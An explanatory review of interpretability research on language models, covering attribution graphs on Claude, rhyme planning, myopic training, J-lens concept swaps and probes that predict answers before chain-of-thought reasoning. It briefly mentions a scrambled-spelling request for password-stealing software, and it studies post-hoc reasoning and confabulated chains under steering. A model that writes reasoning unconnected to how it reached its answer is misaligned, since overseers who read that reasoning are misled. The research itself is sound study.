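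The researchers then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the matching features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain. Substituting features for places that aren't US states also worked, though some had to be activated more strongly, perhaps because they fit less naturally into a calculation about states.

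This demonstration covers only one question. Because a shortcut exists, another question of the same form could depend much less on its intermediate step. Later swaps on 50 two-hop prompts succeeded in 54–70% of trials, depending on the Claude model.

### Adding 36 and 59 by parallel routes

For "calc: 36+59=", the graph splits into parallel paths. In one, which tracks approximate size, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. In another, which tracks only the last digits, a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Both paths contribute to the answer, 95, the only number ending in 5 that is close to 92. The approximate path can be off by up to four without changing the result.

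Addition is unusually easy to check because there are only 10,000 problems with two numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen's team plotted exactly which of these problems activate a feature, and corrected several of their own labels as a result. From ordinary text, they had thought the feature for 6 and 9 was active for any sum ending in 5.

The network has a good reason to use a separate step for pairs of digits. Before the threshold, a feature adds up one contribution from each number, so its values satisfy

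*f*(1, 4) + *f*(2, 3) = *f*(1, 3) + *f*(2, 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for both pairs on the left. But if both values on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. The network therefore can't recognise sums in a single step, but it can recognise particular pairs first and then combine them.

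When the researchers suppressed the feature for the 6 in 36, Claude answered 98, as expected if the rough path still gave a total in the nineties and the last digit came from 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should give 92, but Claude answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The broader and more reliable result is that suppressing the last-digit features left the rough path mostly intact, and suppressing the rough features did not affect the last-digit path.

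Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for 6 and 9 active in text with no plus sign. In one example, Claude had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume numbers count from 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This is a stronger test than another sum would be, because nobody naming the feature would have chosen journal citations as examples of addition.

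When asked how it got 95, Claude said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, but the graph for this longer prompt had the same parallel paths as before. Lindsey's team suggests that Claude learned to explain addition from human explanations but developed its actual method separately during training.

Work by two other groups supports the general picture without relying on transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues cite Nikankin's team, who studied single neurons and found a "bag of heuristics" for sizes and remainders, and Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found directions for a number's size and for its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100.

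### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed that features for the sound of "it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the first word of the new line. The researchers had instead expected Claude to improvise, writing most of the line before choosing a word that fit and rhymed.

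The team suppressed these two features and activated one for "green" at one token position at a time. This affected the last word only at the line break, so the steering probably did not work just by making "green" more probable wherever they applied it.

The features also affected the words in between. The graph for "like" showed that "rabbit" promoted features for comparisons, which often come before phrases such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" changed this part of the line to suit "habit". The researchers also let Claude rewrite the whole line, sampling 500 versions for each intervention, and the line's structure changed to lead up to the new word.

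In a broader test, the researchers took 25 random poems and injected the feature for "rabbit" or "green". Claude ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases, or 35 of 50 if they tried both words on every poem. With "green" injected, Claude followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light," with "Upon the meadow's verdant green." One of the published successes ends in "a timid hare", so either the count or the set of examples includes near misses. That line also suggests that the "rabbit" feature represents the animal as well as the word. Several of the new lines no longer rhyme, so the injected word can override Claude's usual attempt to rhyme.

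The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. In the others, the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words, or Claude may not always plan. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

In 2026, Anthropic repeated the idea with the Jacobian lens, which doesn't need a transcoder. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a couplet about a soldier in which "fight" is readable before the second line begins. Swapping the direction for "fight" with the one for "light" changed the end of that line from "coming fight" to "morning light".

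The change to "morning" is the informative part because it comes before the rhyme. But this is a single example, and because the researchers made the swap at every position, it doesn't show where Claude stored the plan. "Morning" and "light" also often occur together, so adding "light" just before Claude chooses the next word might favour "morning" by association, even without a plan to end the line with "light". This objection applies less to the "green" experiment, because steering at the line break affected a word much further on.

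### Planning or a by-product of prediction

Language models are trained to predict the next token, so it isn't obvious why they would prepare for later ones. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) considers two explanations. Under pre-caching, the model computes information that doesn't help predict the next token, because that information will help with later ones. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes what helps predict the next token, and this turns out to help with later ones too.

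To separate the two, they trained models "myopically". Ordinary training adjusts the computation at each position to reduce errors there and at all later positions. Myopic training blocks the error signal from later positions. The model can still use earlier tokens, but training doesn't encourage it to compute anything for use at later positions.

They first built a task that requires preparation. The model receives a series of random numbers and sometimes has to apply a complicated function to each of the previous ten and add up the results. Computing all ten values at once is hard for a two-layer model, but it can compute one at each position and add them up later. When a sum was required 30% of the time, the ordinary model had a loss of 0.003 and the myopic one 1.03, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. Transformers can clearly learn this kind of pre-caching when a task requires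 it.

On ordinary English, the difference was much smaller. The team trained models of the same size as the smallest GPT-2:

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowers the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model, and the myopic model gets 1.93 of that, or 94%. The remaining 0.12 means that the ordinary model typically gives the correct token about 13% more probability than the myopic model does, which isn't negligible. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do. They also found that pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

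These results conflict less with the rhyme experiments than they seem to. Wu asks why training produces information about later words, whereas the interventions test whether a trained model uses that information. Looking ahead can also help a model predict the next token. In *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one of the Anthropic researchers gives the example of answering "What do you call someone who studies the stars?" Claude must already have predicted "astronomer" to choose "An" over "A".

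"Fight" also helps predict "coming", so myopic training could produce it at that position. "Rabbit" at the line break is harder to explain as a breadcrumb, because it should do little to help predict "His". Pre-caching would explain it, but so would at least one other possibility.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, point out that a transformer uses the same weights at every position. If a feature is useful at the end of a line, training may produce weights that also compute it earlier, where it has no immediate use. They call this circuit sharing. In a model trained on Othello games, they found that pre-caching and circuit sharing had both helped produce features for squares that made no difference to the next legal moves, and that circuit sharing had contributed more.

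They also repeated myopic training with tiny models on simple children's stories. The loss was 3.29, compared with 2.53 for ordinary training, a gap about six times as large as in Wu's experiment. The two gaps aren't strictly comparable because the data and models differ, but the need for pre-caching evidently depends a lot on the text. Pre-caching wasn't needed for grammar, which probes could read about equally well from the myopic and ordinary models.

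Rofin's team then tested the open-weight model Gemma 2 2B. They removed sparse autoencoder features one at a time and measured the ratio of each removal's effect on later predictions to its effect on the next one. A high ratio suggests pre-caching. They also trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from the same activations. These maps relied less on features with high ratios than on others, whereas they should have relied mainly on high-ratio features if pre-caching were responsible for look-ahead.

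Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It is good evidence about ordinary text, where the next few words are often predictable from the topic or a common phrase, but weak evidence about couplets, which would have been rare in the maps' training data. A feature that matters once per line of verse could have almost no effect on the average.

Another test suggests that how far models look ahead depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes models trained on artificial grammars and on path-finding. The researchers compressed each model's internal computation into a code and measured how much information the code contained about later tokens. In the grammar task, the information mostly concerned the next few tokens. In the longer path-finding task, the amount of information stayed comparatively high for more distant tokens, even with ordinary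 next-token training. This measure only shows a correlation, though. If the prompt determines the path, information about the prompt is also information about later steps, whether or not the model has worked them out.

A more direct test would be to train one model myopically on couplets and another in the ordinary way, then look for planned rhymes at the line break in both. If they appeared only in the ordinary model, pre-caching would be the best explanation.

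### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so someone who traces a new prompt should expect to learn little most of the time. The cases they published, which they describe as existence proofs, come from that quarter. The Dallas graph is good evidence that Claude can infer an unstated step in a single forward pass, but it doesn't show how often Claude does so.

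Error terms are one reason tracing can fail. They affect later features but have no inputs, so any path that reaches one stops there. When a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, Claude refused, but nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

A more basic problem is that the method copies attention patterns without explaining them. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude predicts "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that Claude looked there because the word follows "Aunt". When Claude chose 1945 from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the letter "B" back to the correct option, but didn't show how Claude knew that the option was correct. *Tracing Attention Computation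 Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) added a way to explain attention patterns by the features that produce them.

A graph also shows only active features, although an answer may depend on a feature being inactive. Claude has features for declining to answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. To explain why Claude confidently invents a fact, researchers need to know why the declining features were inactive. They found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", but they had to suspect the mechanism first.

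Even where the graph looks complete, the copy may work differently from the original. In the 18-layer model, the predicted influence of one feature on another agreed fairly well with the effect of removing it (a rank correlation of 0.72). Changes made to the copy and the original had similar effects one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew quickly over further layers. Long chains of features are therefore less trustworthy than single links. The intervention tests are also fairly coarse, because the researchers usually change whole groups of features, often by more than the features vary naturally, and choose the layer where the effect is largest.

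For these reasons, the change in Claude's answer is better evidence than the graph that led to the experiment. The answer "Sacramento" would be just as informative if the researchers had found the California features in some other way.

People outside Anthropic can't run these experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they can apply the method to open models with *circuit-tracer*. This software library builds attribution graphs from ready-made transcoders and lets users set features to any value. Such tests could show how often the same kind of circuit appears across many prompts and models, which can't be determined from Anthropic's selected examples.

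## Swapping unwritten intermediate steps to see if the answer changes

Current models can answer some two-hop questions without writing any reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers nearly all of the 50 two-hop prompts in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* correctly, and Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. Gurnee's team assembled the prompts to study intermediate steps, so the score isn't an estimate of how well Claude answers two-hop questions in general.

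A correct answer also doesn't show whether the model used the intermediate step or a direct link between question and answer. On the web-spinning prompt, replacing the unwritten step "spider" with "ant" at every token position changed Claude's top prediction from 8 to 6, whereas a direct link would have left it at 8.

### How the swap works

The swap uses two J-lens vectors, *v_s* for the original concept and *v_t* for its substitute. It works out how much of each vector the activation *h* contains and exchanges the two amounts:

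*c* = *V*⁺*h*

*h′* = *h* + *V*(σ(*c*) − *c*)

Here *V* is a table with the two vectors as its columns, and *V*⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which finds the two amounts that come closest to rebuilding *h*. The list *c* holds these amounts, and σ reverses their order. With only two vectors, the second formula simplifies to

*h′* = *h* + (*c_s* − *c_t*)(*v_t* − *v_s*)

Suppose the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation is (3.6, 0.8, 5). The activation contains three units of spider and one of ant, since 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3.6, 0.8, 0). Swapping these amounts gives one unit of spider and three of ant, so the activation becomes (2.8, 2.4, 5). The 5 represents everything else in the activation and doesn't change. Taking the dot product of the original activation with the ant vector would have given 2.8 units of ant instead of one,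 because the two vectors aren't orthogonal.

Ordinary steering leaves the original concept in place and requires the researcher to choose a strength, whereas in a swap the activation determines the strength. In the simplified formula, the change depends on the difference between the two amounts. This is a weakness because if the activation contains hardly any "spider", the swap does hardly anything, even if the model represents the spider in some other direction.

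### Results on two-hop prompts

For the 50 two-hop prompts, Gurnee and colleagues picked each substitute at random from the same category as the true intermediate. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer that fits the substitute became the model's top prediction. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

General damage to the model can't easily explain these successes, because damage wouldn't particularly favor the number of legs on an ant as the answer. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions succeeded less often in all three models, but the basic result doesn't depend on the new lens. Li and colleagues had already used the logit lens to find intermediates in the middle layers and redirect the answers.

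The failed swaps are harder to interpret, because Claude may have gone from the prompt to the answer without an intermediate step, or it may have represented that step along a direction that doesn't match any single token.

In another example, the prompt asks in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"). Claude answers 大 ("big"), and the J-lens shows the English words "big" and "bigger" before the answer appears. When the team swapped these for "long" and "longer", the answer changed to 长 ("long"). This suggests that Claude finds the opposite in a form close to English and then translates it. Nanda is more cautious about this example because he expects the vectors for "big" and 大 to overlap considerably, so swapping one could partly swap the other.

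### Does the intermediate already contain the answer?

The same objection applies to the spider example. If the "spider" vector points partly towards "8" and the "ant" vector partly towards "6", swapping them could change the answer directly, without Claude recalling how many legs an ant has.

To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves, and applied both kinds of swap at different depths. In successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier than the answer swap (median). If overlap were responsible, any activation that contained "spider" would also contain some "8", so the two swaps would make much the same change and should start to work at the same depth. The earlier effect is good evidence that Claude uses the intermediate before it has worked out the answer.

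Nanda considers a related explanation for prompts such as "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". A model might add a general direction for Frenchness to one for capital cities and get "Paris", working out both parts in parallel without first identifying France. He thinks this is unlikely for Claude, since swapping "France" and swapping "Paris" should then work about equally well at the same layers. His team did see this on some prompts in Qwen 3.6 27B, so the explanation is still possible for those prompts.

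This objection applies much less to an experiment in which Claude chooses between two letters. Claude is shown a record of past choices that ends with A, and is told that the latest outcome made it either happy or sad. It has to consider whether to repeat or switch its last choice, then reply with a single letter. It chose A in the happy version and B in the sad one. At the full stop that ends the prompt, the J-lens showed words like "repeat" and "continuation" in the happy version, and "switch" and "change" in the sad one. The prompt names both strategies, so copying doesn't explain why only the appropriate one was strong. When the team replaced one strategy's directions with the other's, Claude's choice flipped in both versions.

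"Switch" leads to B only because the last choice was A, so there is little reason for the "switch" vector to contain "B". Nanda finds the result particularly compelling and has no good alternative explanation. However, the published example is only one pair of prompts. A useful further test would be to use a record ending in B, where installing "switch" should produce A. The experiment does not test whether Claude has emotions, since "happy" and "sad" are only words in the prompt.

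### Swapping a direction found without the lens

All these swaps use J-lens vectors, so they don't show whether other directions would work equally well. To test this, the researchers took 90 two-hop prompts and built a probe for each intermediate without using the lens. For China, for example, they averaged activations over prompts that hint at China in different ways and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all intermediates. They split each probe into a J-space part, made from 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part typically explained only 10–15% of the probe's variance.

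| What the team swapped | New answer on top |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space readings held at their original values | 6% |

The remainder alone changed the answer on more than a quarter of the prompts. This effect nearly disappeared when the team held the J-space readings fixed, so most of it seems to pass through J-space, as in the test where Claude named a sport.

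But holding the readings at their original values also keeps "China" available to every later layer. The 6% therefore shows that the J-space version usually determines the answer when it conflicts with the remainder. This is slightly weaker than showing that the remainder cannot affect the answer in any other way.

### Two hidden steps in one calculation

For "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the J-lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in the order the calculation requires. The researchers then checked the order in Opus 4.5 without the lens. They averaged activations over many prompts in which the first sum had a different value, subtracted the average over prompts in which it was 21, and added the difference to one layer at a time.

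Changing 21 in this way redirected the answer at around layer 71, on the scale from 0 to 100, but not at earlier or later layers. Changing 42 worked at around layer 79, and changing 49 worked only in the last few layers. These depths match those at which each number became prominent in the J-lens, which makes it much less likely that the order comes from how the lens reads numbers at different depths.

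J-lens swaps on Sonnet 4.5 test what the model does with each value. In three cases, the answer implied by the swap rose from a negligible probability to the top prediction:

| Original | Substitute | Calculation implied | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| 42 | 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| "doubled" | "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |

The first two swaps both insert 63 but produce different answers, because the model applies the steps that remain at that point in the calculation. If 63 only pushed the model towards some associated output, it shouldn't matter which number it replaced.

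The third swap suggests that Claude combines the multiplication sign and the 2 into a single operation, doubling. The number 2 never appeared as a separate item in the team's analysis.

By contrast, swapping either input to the first addition (4 or 17) had essentially no effect, even though Claude needs both to get 21. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the first addition happens outside J-space. Swapping the final 7 made the answer that matched the new number much more likely, but 49 remained the most likely answer. When they drew a graph of the whole calculation from J-lens vectors, most of the influence on the output passed through parts of the activations that those vectors don't capture. The swaps therefore show some important steps in the calculation, but not all of it.

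Claude can also calculate while writing something unrelated. The team told it to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying the sentence about the crooked painting. Claude wrote only the sentence, but the readout showed "nine" in the middle of "crookedly" and then "seven" at later layers.

When Claude had to silently solve an arithmetic problem while also thinking about a concept such as citrus fruits, the arithmetic answer reached the readout's top five in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when it had only the arithmetic. The concept and the answer tended to appear at different tokens. These results come from readouts without swaps, so they are weaker evidence of what Claude used than swap results would be.

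### Tasks that bypass these vectors

Some tasks continue normally after a swap even though the model clearly uses the relevant information. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" made Claude name a French author, give "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as the word for hello, and give the franc instead of the peseta as the currency before the euro, but Claude still continued a passage in Spanish. The full experiment used eight passages, and answers that named the language or reasoned from it followed the swap on essentially every trial.

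Claude's continuations were largely unaffected, and so was its ability to notice a French sentence inserted into a Spanish passage. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often for every kind of task, so its presence there isn't enough to show that a task depends on it.

A weakness of the design is that the researchers made the swap only at the tokens of the question. The activations for the passage itself remained unchanged, and Claude could have used those when continuing the text or looking for the French sentence. The results still show that naming a language and writing in it depend on different information at the question, but not that Claude would keep writing Spanish if the team had swapped the word throughout the prompt.

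In the line-width experiment, Claude broke its lines at about the right column, with no numbers in the readout. Swapping every value in the forties for one in the sixties, at every position, didn't change where it broke the line. But with no numbers in J-space, there was almost nothing to swap, so this result adds little to what the readout had already shown.

When asked how long the line was, Claude answered 46, and the same swap changed the answer to 65. When asked for the first letter of the line's length, it answered "F", and the swap changed the answer to "S", as in "sixty". Numbers appeared at even more positions for this question than for the direct one, although Claude never wrote a number. The pattern was similar across eleven passages.

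Other properties of a text also enter J-space mainly when a question requires naming them. In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. Claude predicted "unacceptable", and "adjective" did not appear in the readout. When asked for the next word's part of speech, Claude answered "adjective", and related tokens appeared at three positions in the passage. Claude needs to respect the grammar in both cases, but it only has to name the part of speech in the second.

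A probe for verb tense gave further evidence that Claude stores such properties in another form. The team removed the probe's J-space part and tested the rest on past-tense sentences. The probe's reading rose by about six standard deviations, although "past" remained far down the J-lens ranking. When the team told Claude to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past, "past" became much stronger in the J-lens readout, but the probe's reading hardly changed.

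Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes continuing a passage as automatic, like speaking grammatically without thinking about grammar. This intuitive comparison doesn't independently explain why the task bypasses J-space, because the paper suggests that automatic processing in a language model could be defined as processing that doesn't depend on J-space. The team also acknowledges that it can't predict whether a given task will need J-space.

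The effect of removing a concept can depend on the layer. The researchers gave Claude sentences that imply something without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. Claude then had to name either the implied country or a different one. Across 63 such items, removing the vector for the implied concept in layers 38–54 barely affected Claude's ability to name the concept, but Claude failed about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid it. Removing the vector in layers 75–92 made Claude less likely to name the concept under either instruction. Claude seems to use the earlier representation to avoid the word and the later one to say it.

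### Removing the most active vectors

To measure how much Claude depends on J-space more generally, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token position across a band of layers. They kept any vector whose token was among the ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation wouldn't simply prevent Claude from writing its answer. Light, medium and heavy versions covered different ranges of layers.

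Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on the two-hop prompts to near zero, but predictions on ordinary text changed much less at most positions. Where they did change, Claude often remained fluent but lost information it had inferred from the context, such as the topic of a medical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

The team then tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks. Even heavy ablation had almost no effect on five: multiple-choice questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment and judging whether sentences are grammatical. On seven others, Sonnet's scores fell well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5 without ablation. These were two-hop questions, analogies, trivia questions, translation, summarisation, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets.

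The trivia result fits poorly with Anthropic's summary, which lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve J-space. It might be more accurate to say that Claude can still recognise a correct answer, as in a multiple-choice test, but has more trouble producing one itself. The grammar and sentiment tasks also fit this description, because they only require Claude to judge text it is given.

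The last two tasks used the same problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level mathematics. Claude was much more robust to ablation when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues think this is because Claude doesn't have to hold the steps in J-space once it writes them down. This is plausible, but their ablation method probably contributes too. When Claude writes out its reasoning, each intermediate number is at some point a likely next token, so the ablation leaves its vector in place there, whereas it can remove that vector when Claude answers directly. Removing all of the most active vectors, including those for likely next tokens, would help show how much this matters.

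The team also removed the ten strongest vectors in layers 38–54 while Claude described its own stream of consciousness. The text became more mechanical and contained less language about experience, whereas other changes of the same size had little effect. The same happened when Claude described another person's experience, so the result concerns how Claude writes about experience in general.

### Why many swaps fail

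If many parts of the model use the same representation of a concept, swapping it once should change the answers to many kinds of question. In one test, replacing the representation of France with that of China changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic argues that these answers must all use one representation, because separate copies for each kind of question would not have changed together.

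The broader test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each. Only 76 of 192 swaps made the expected answer rank first. Swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 cases, while swaps between numbers failed in all 48. Swaps between months had partial success, and swaps between animals rarely worked. The argument for a shared representation is therefore convincing for countries, but this test gives little support for extending it to every kind of concept.

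After a failed swap, Claude usually still gave the original answer, and the expected answer often appeared further down its list of predictions. Doubling the change raised the number of successes to 101, which suggests that some of the failed swaps had moved the activation in the right direction but not far enough. But a double-strength swap is less natural. In the spider example, it would leave minus one unit of spider and five units of ant, although the activation originally contained only four units of the two combined.

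The failures were concentrated where the original concept's J-lens vector was only weakly active. The vectors for country names were the most active, and those for number words the least. This is expected from the swap formula, because a swap can only exchange the amounts present. The number result may mean that Claude calculates with small numbers outside J-space, or that the directions it uses for them don't match the vectors for the words. The calculation with 21 and 42 shows that number swaps can work, at least for values the model has computed.

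Another difference is that the prompt in this test contains the word the researchers are trying to replace, so layers before the swap may already have used it. The two-hop prompts don't name the intermediate step, so Claude has fewer other sources for it.

Multi-token names cause further failures. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, Claude answers "Russian". The J-lens has a vector only for the first token of "Tchaikovsky", and swapping it doesn't produce the right change. The template lens has a vector for the whole name, and replacing it with the one for "Beethoven" changes the answer to "German". On a set of 112 swaps, the J-lens did much worse with longer names than with single tokens, but the template lens didn't. Some J-lens swaps therefore fail because of the lens's limited vocabulary, and these failures don't show that Claude skipped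 the intermediate step.

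## Predicting the answer before the chain of thought begins

A model may settle on an answer before it writes the first word of its reasoning. To test this, researchers save the activation at the last token before the reasoning starts, let the model finish, and train a probe to predict the final answer from the saved activation. If the probe also works on new questions, they can steer the model's activations along the probe's direction during the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

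Studies of this kind ask four different questions, which are easy to confuse:

- Which answer will the model give?
- Will that answer be correct?
- When does the model's preference stop changing?
- Can the written reasoning still change the answer?

Suppose a model has to say whether a sentence about a soldier using an iPhone at Iwo Jima contains an anachronism, and it leans towards "no" before it starts reasoning. A probe for the answer should predict "no", and a probe for correctness should predict a mistake. If the model then mentions the date of the battle in its reasoning and switches to "yes", both predictions will be wrong, even though both probes may have read the activation accurately.

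### Reading a yes or no in advance

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether a probe could predict a model's answer before its chain of thought began. They used five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a social action is acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from some premises. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they read the activation at the colon. Their probe was the difference-in-means direction between "yes" and "no" answers, computed from 500 training questions per task. The options A and B came in random order, so a probe couldn't succeed by predicting the letter.

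They also altered the chain of thought for 50 correct answers per model and task. One version replaced it with an ellipsis, and the other with a similar chain that implied the opposite answer. The table gives the range over the five models. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Task | Probe AUC | Answers changed, no chain | Answers changed, wrong chain |
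|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social actions | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logic | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probes predict the model's own answers, including its mistakes. Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered only 67% of the anachronism questions correctly after reasoning. A probe that had just learned to infer the correct answers from the questions would predict the model's answers with an AUC of around 0.7 or 0.8, but the actual probe reached 0.988.

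Probes did worst on logic, the task where written reasoning generally helped most. Reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on logic from 65% to 90% but made almost no difference on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models work out their answers to logic questions while they write. Gemma 2 2B doesn't fit this explanation, because reasoning didn't improve its accuracy on logic and its probe still reached only 0.69. Its answers may have been close to guesses, which no probe could predict well.

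The ellipsis test shows that most of these answers don't need the chain of thought. Cox's team treats it as the direct evidence that the answer comes first, but the model could still work out the answer after the ellipsis, because it can draw on the whole question again at each token of "So the best answer is:" before it responds. On logic questions, removing the chain changed none of Qwen 2.5 3B's 50 answers, yet the probe at the colon before the chain had an AUC of only 0.69.

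Answers on the anachronism task could be predicted almost perfectly before the chain of thought began. Even so, a misleading chain changed more than half of them in every model.

### Steering towards the other answer

To test whether the probe's direction affects the answer, the same team added it at every token after the prompt, at strengths up to 20 times its natural length. For comparison, they added random directions that were perpendicular to it and equally long. The probe's direction changed more answers in every combination of model and task. The share of answers changed by random directions levelled off at around half, as it would if the model were guessing between two options. The gap was widest in the two largest models, mainly because random directions changed fewer of their answers.

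The steering continued through the final answer, so it may have changed the choice of answer directly rather than through a belief that guides the reasoning. Because the options were in random order, the vector couldn't simply push the model towards "A", but it could push it towards whichever option began with "Yes". Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering just before the final answer, which they haven't yet tried.

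Cox's team also had GPT-5-mini classify the reasoning in cases where steering had produced a wrong answer. In some chains, the model invented a premise that supported the wrong answer, which the team calls confabulation. In one, the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then judged a sentence about him plausible. In other chains, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow. One model wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that limes are the cheapest. The remaining chains had both faults.

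Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation shows intact reasoning, since the model has to choose a falsehood that fits. They also argue that true premises followed by the wrong conclusion show that steering can bypass the written reasoning. Both arguments are reasonable for the chains they describe, but these may be a minority. In a random sample of 200 chains that the team drew to check the judge's consistency, the judge had originally classified 47 as confabulated, 40 as having true premises but an unsupported conclusion, and 108 as having both faults. It classified the other five as sound, which must be wrong because their answers were incorrect. Chains with both faults became more common as steering got stronger, so general damage probably explains much of what the models wrote, even if it can't explain why the probe's direction worked better than random ones.

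### Deciding whether to use a tool

Many models can call tools such as a search engine or a weather service, and have to decide whether a request needs one. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied this decision in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, two open models trained to reason before they answer. In some examples a tool fitted the request, and in others no tool did or the user had left out necessary information.

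A probe applied just before the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would call a tool. Its AUC was above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. The predictions became less accurate about 5% of the way through the reasoning and were nearly perfect again by the end. The decision the probe read at the start matched the one at the end more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, either the early reading was wrong or the decision changed during the reasoning.

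Esakkiraja and colleagues report no text-only baseline, so it is unclear how much of this one could predict from the prompt's text alone. The prompt often makes it obvious whether a tool fits the request. BFCL, one of the two benchmarks, also combines requests that the tools can't serve with simple solvable ones from a separate collection, so a probe could do well partly by recognising which collection a request came from.

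The steering results are more informative. The team made a vector from the activations before the reasoning and added or subtracted it while the model processed the prompt and wrote its response. The table gives the share of 100 examples in which steering at the highest strength changed the decision. The other benchmark is When2Call.

| Model and benchmark | Steered away from a tool call | Steered towards a tool call |
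|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call, reasoning off | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL, reasoning off | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The abstract gives the range as 7–79%, although the lowest rate at full strength is 11%. As a control, the team steered with a direction that separates true from false statements, taken from an unrelated task, and it changed no decisions. General damage to the model is therefore unlikely to explain the changed decisions, though a single unrelated direction is a less thorough control than the many random directions Cox's team used.

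In all four comparisons, Qwen3-4B was easier to steer when it reasoned than when it answered directly. If the model had already decided and its reasoning didn't affect the decision, reasoning should have made little difference to how easily it could be steered. As with steering towards "wait", the steered text may push the decision further. A longer response may also give the vector more tokens to act on. Adding the vector only at the last token of the prompt would help distinguish these explanations, and would test more directly whether an early decision controls the later one.

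One user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" when its only tool set the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it couldn't play songs. When steered toward tool use, it noted the same mismatch but then set the volume to 100. Another user wanted a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton. The unsteered model searched for one immediately. When steered away from tool use, it questioned whether the city name also needed a state, wrote nearly three times as much, and asked the user for more information.

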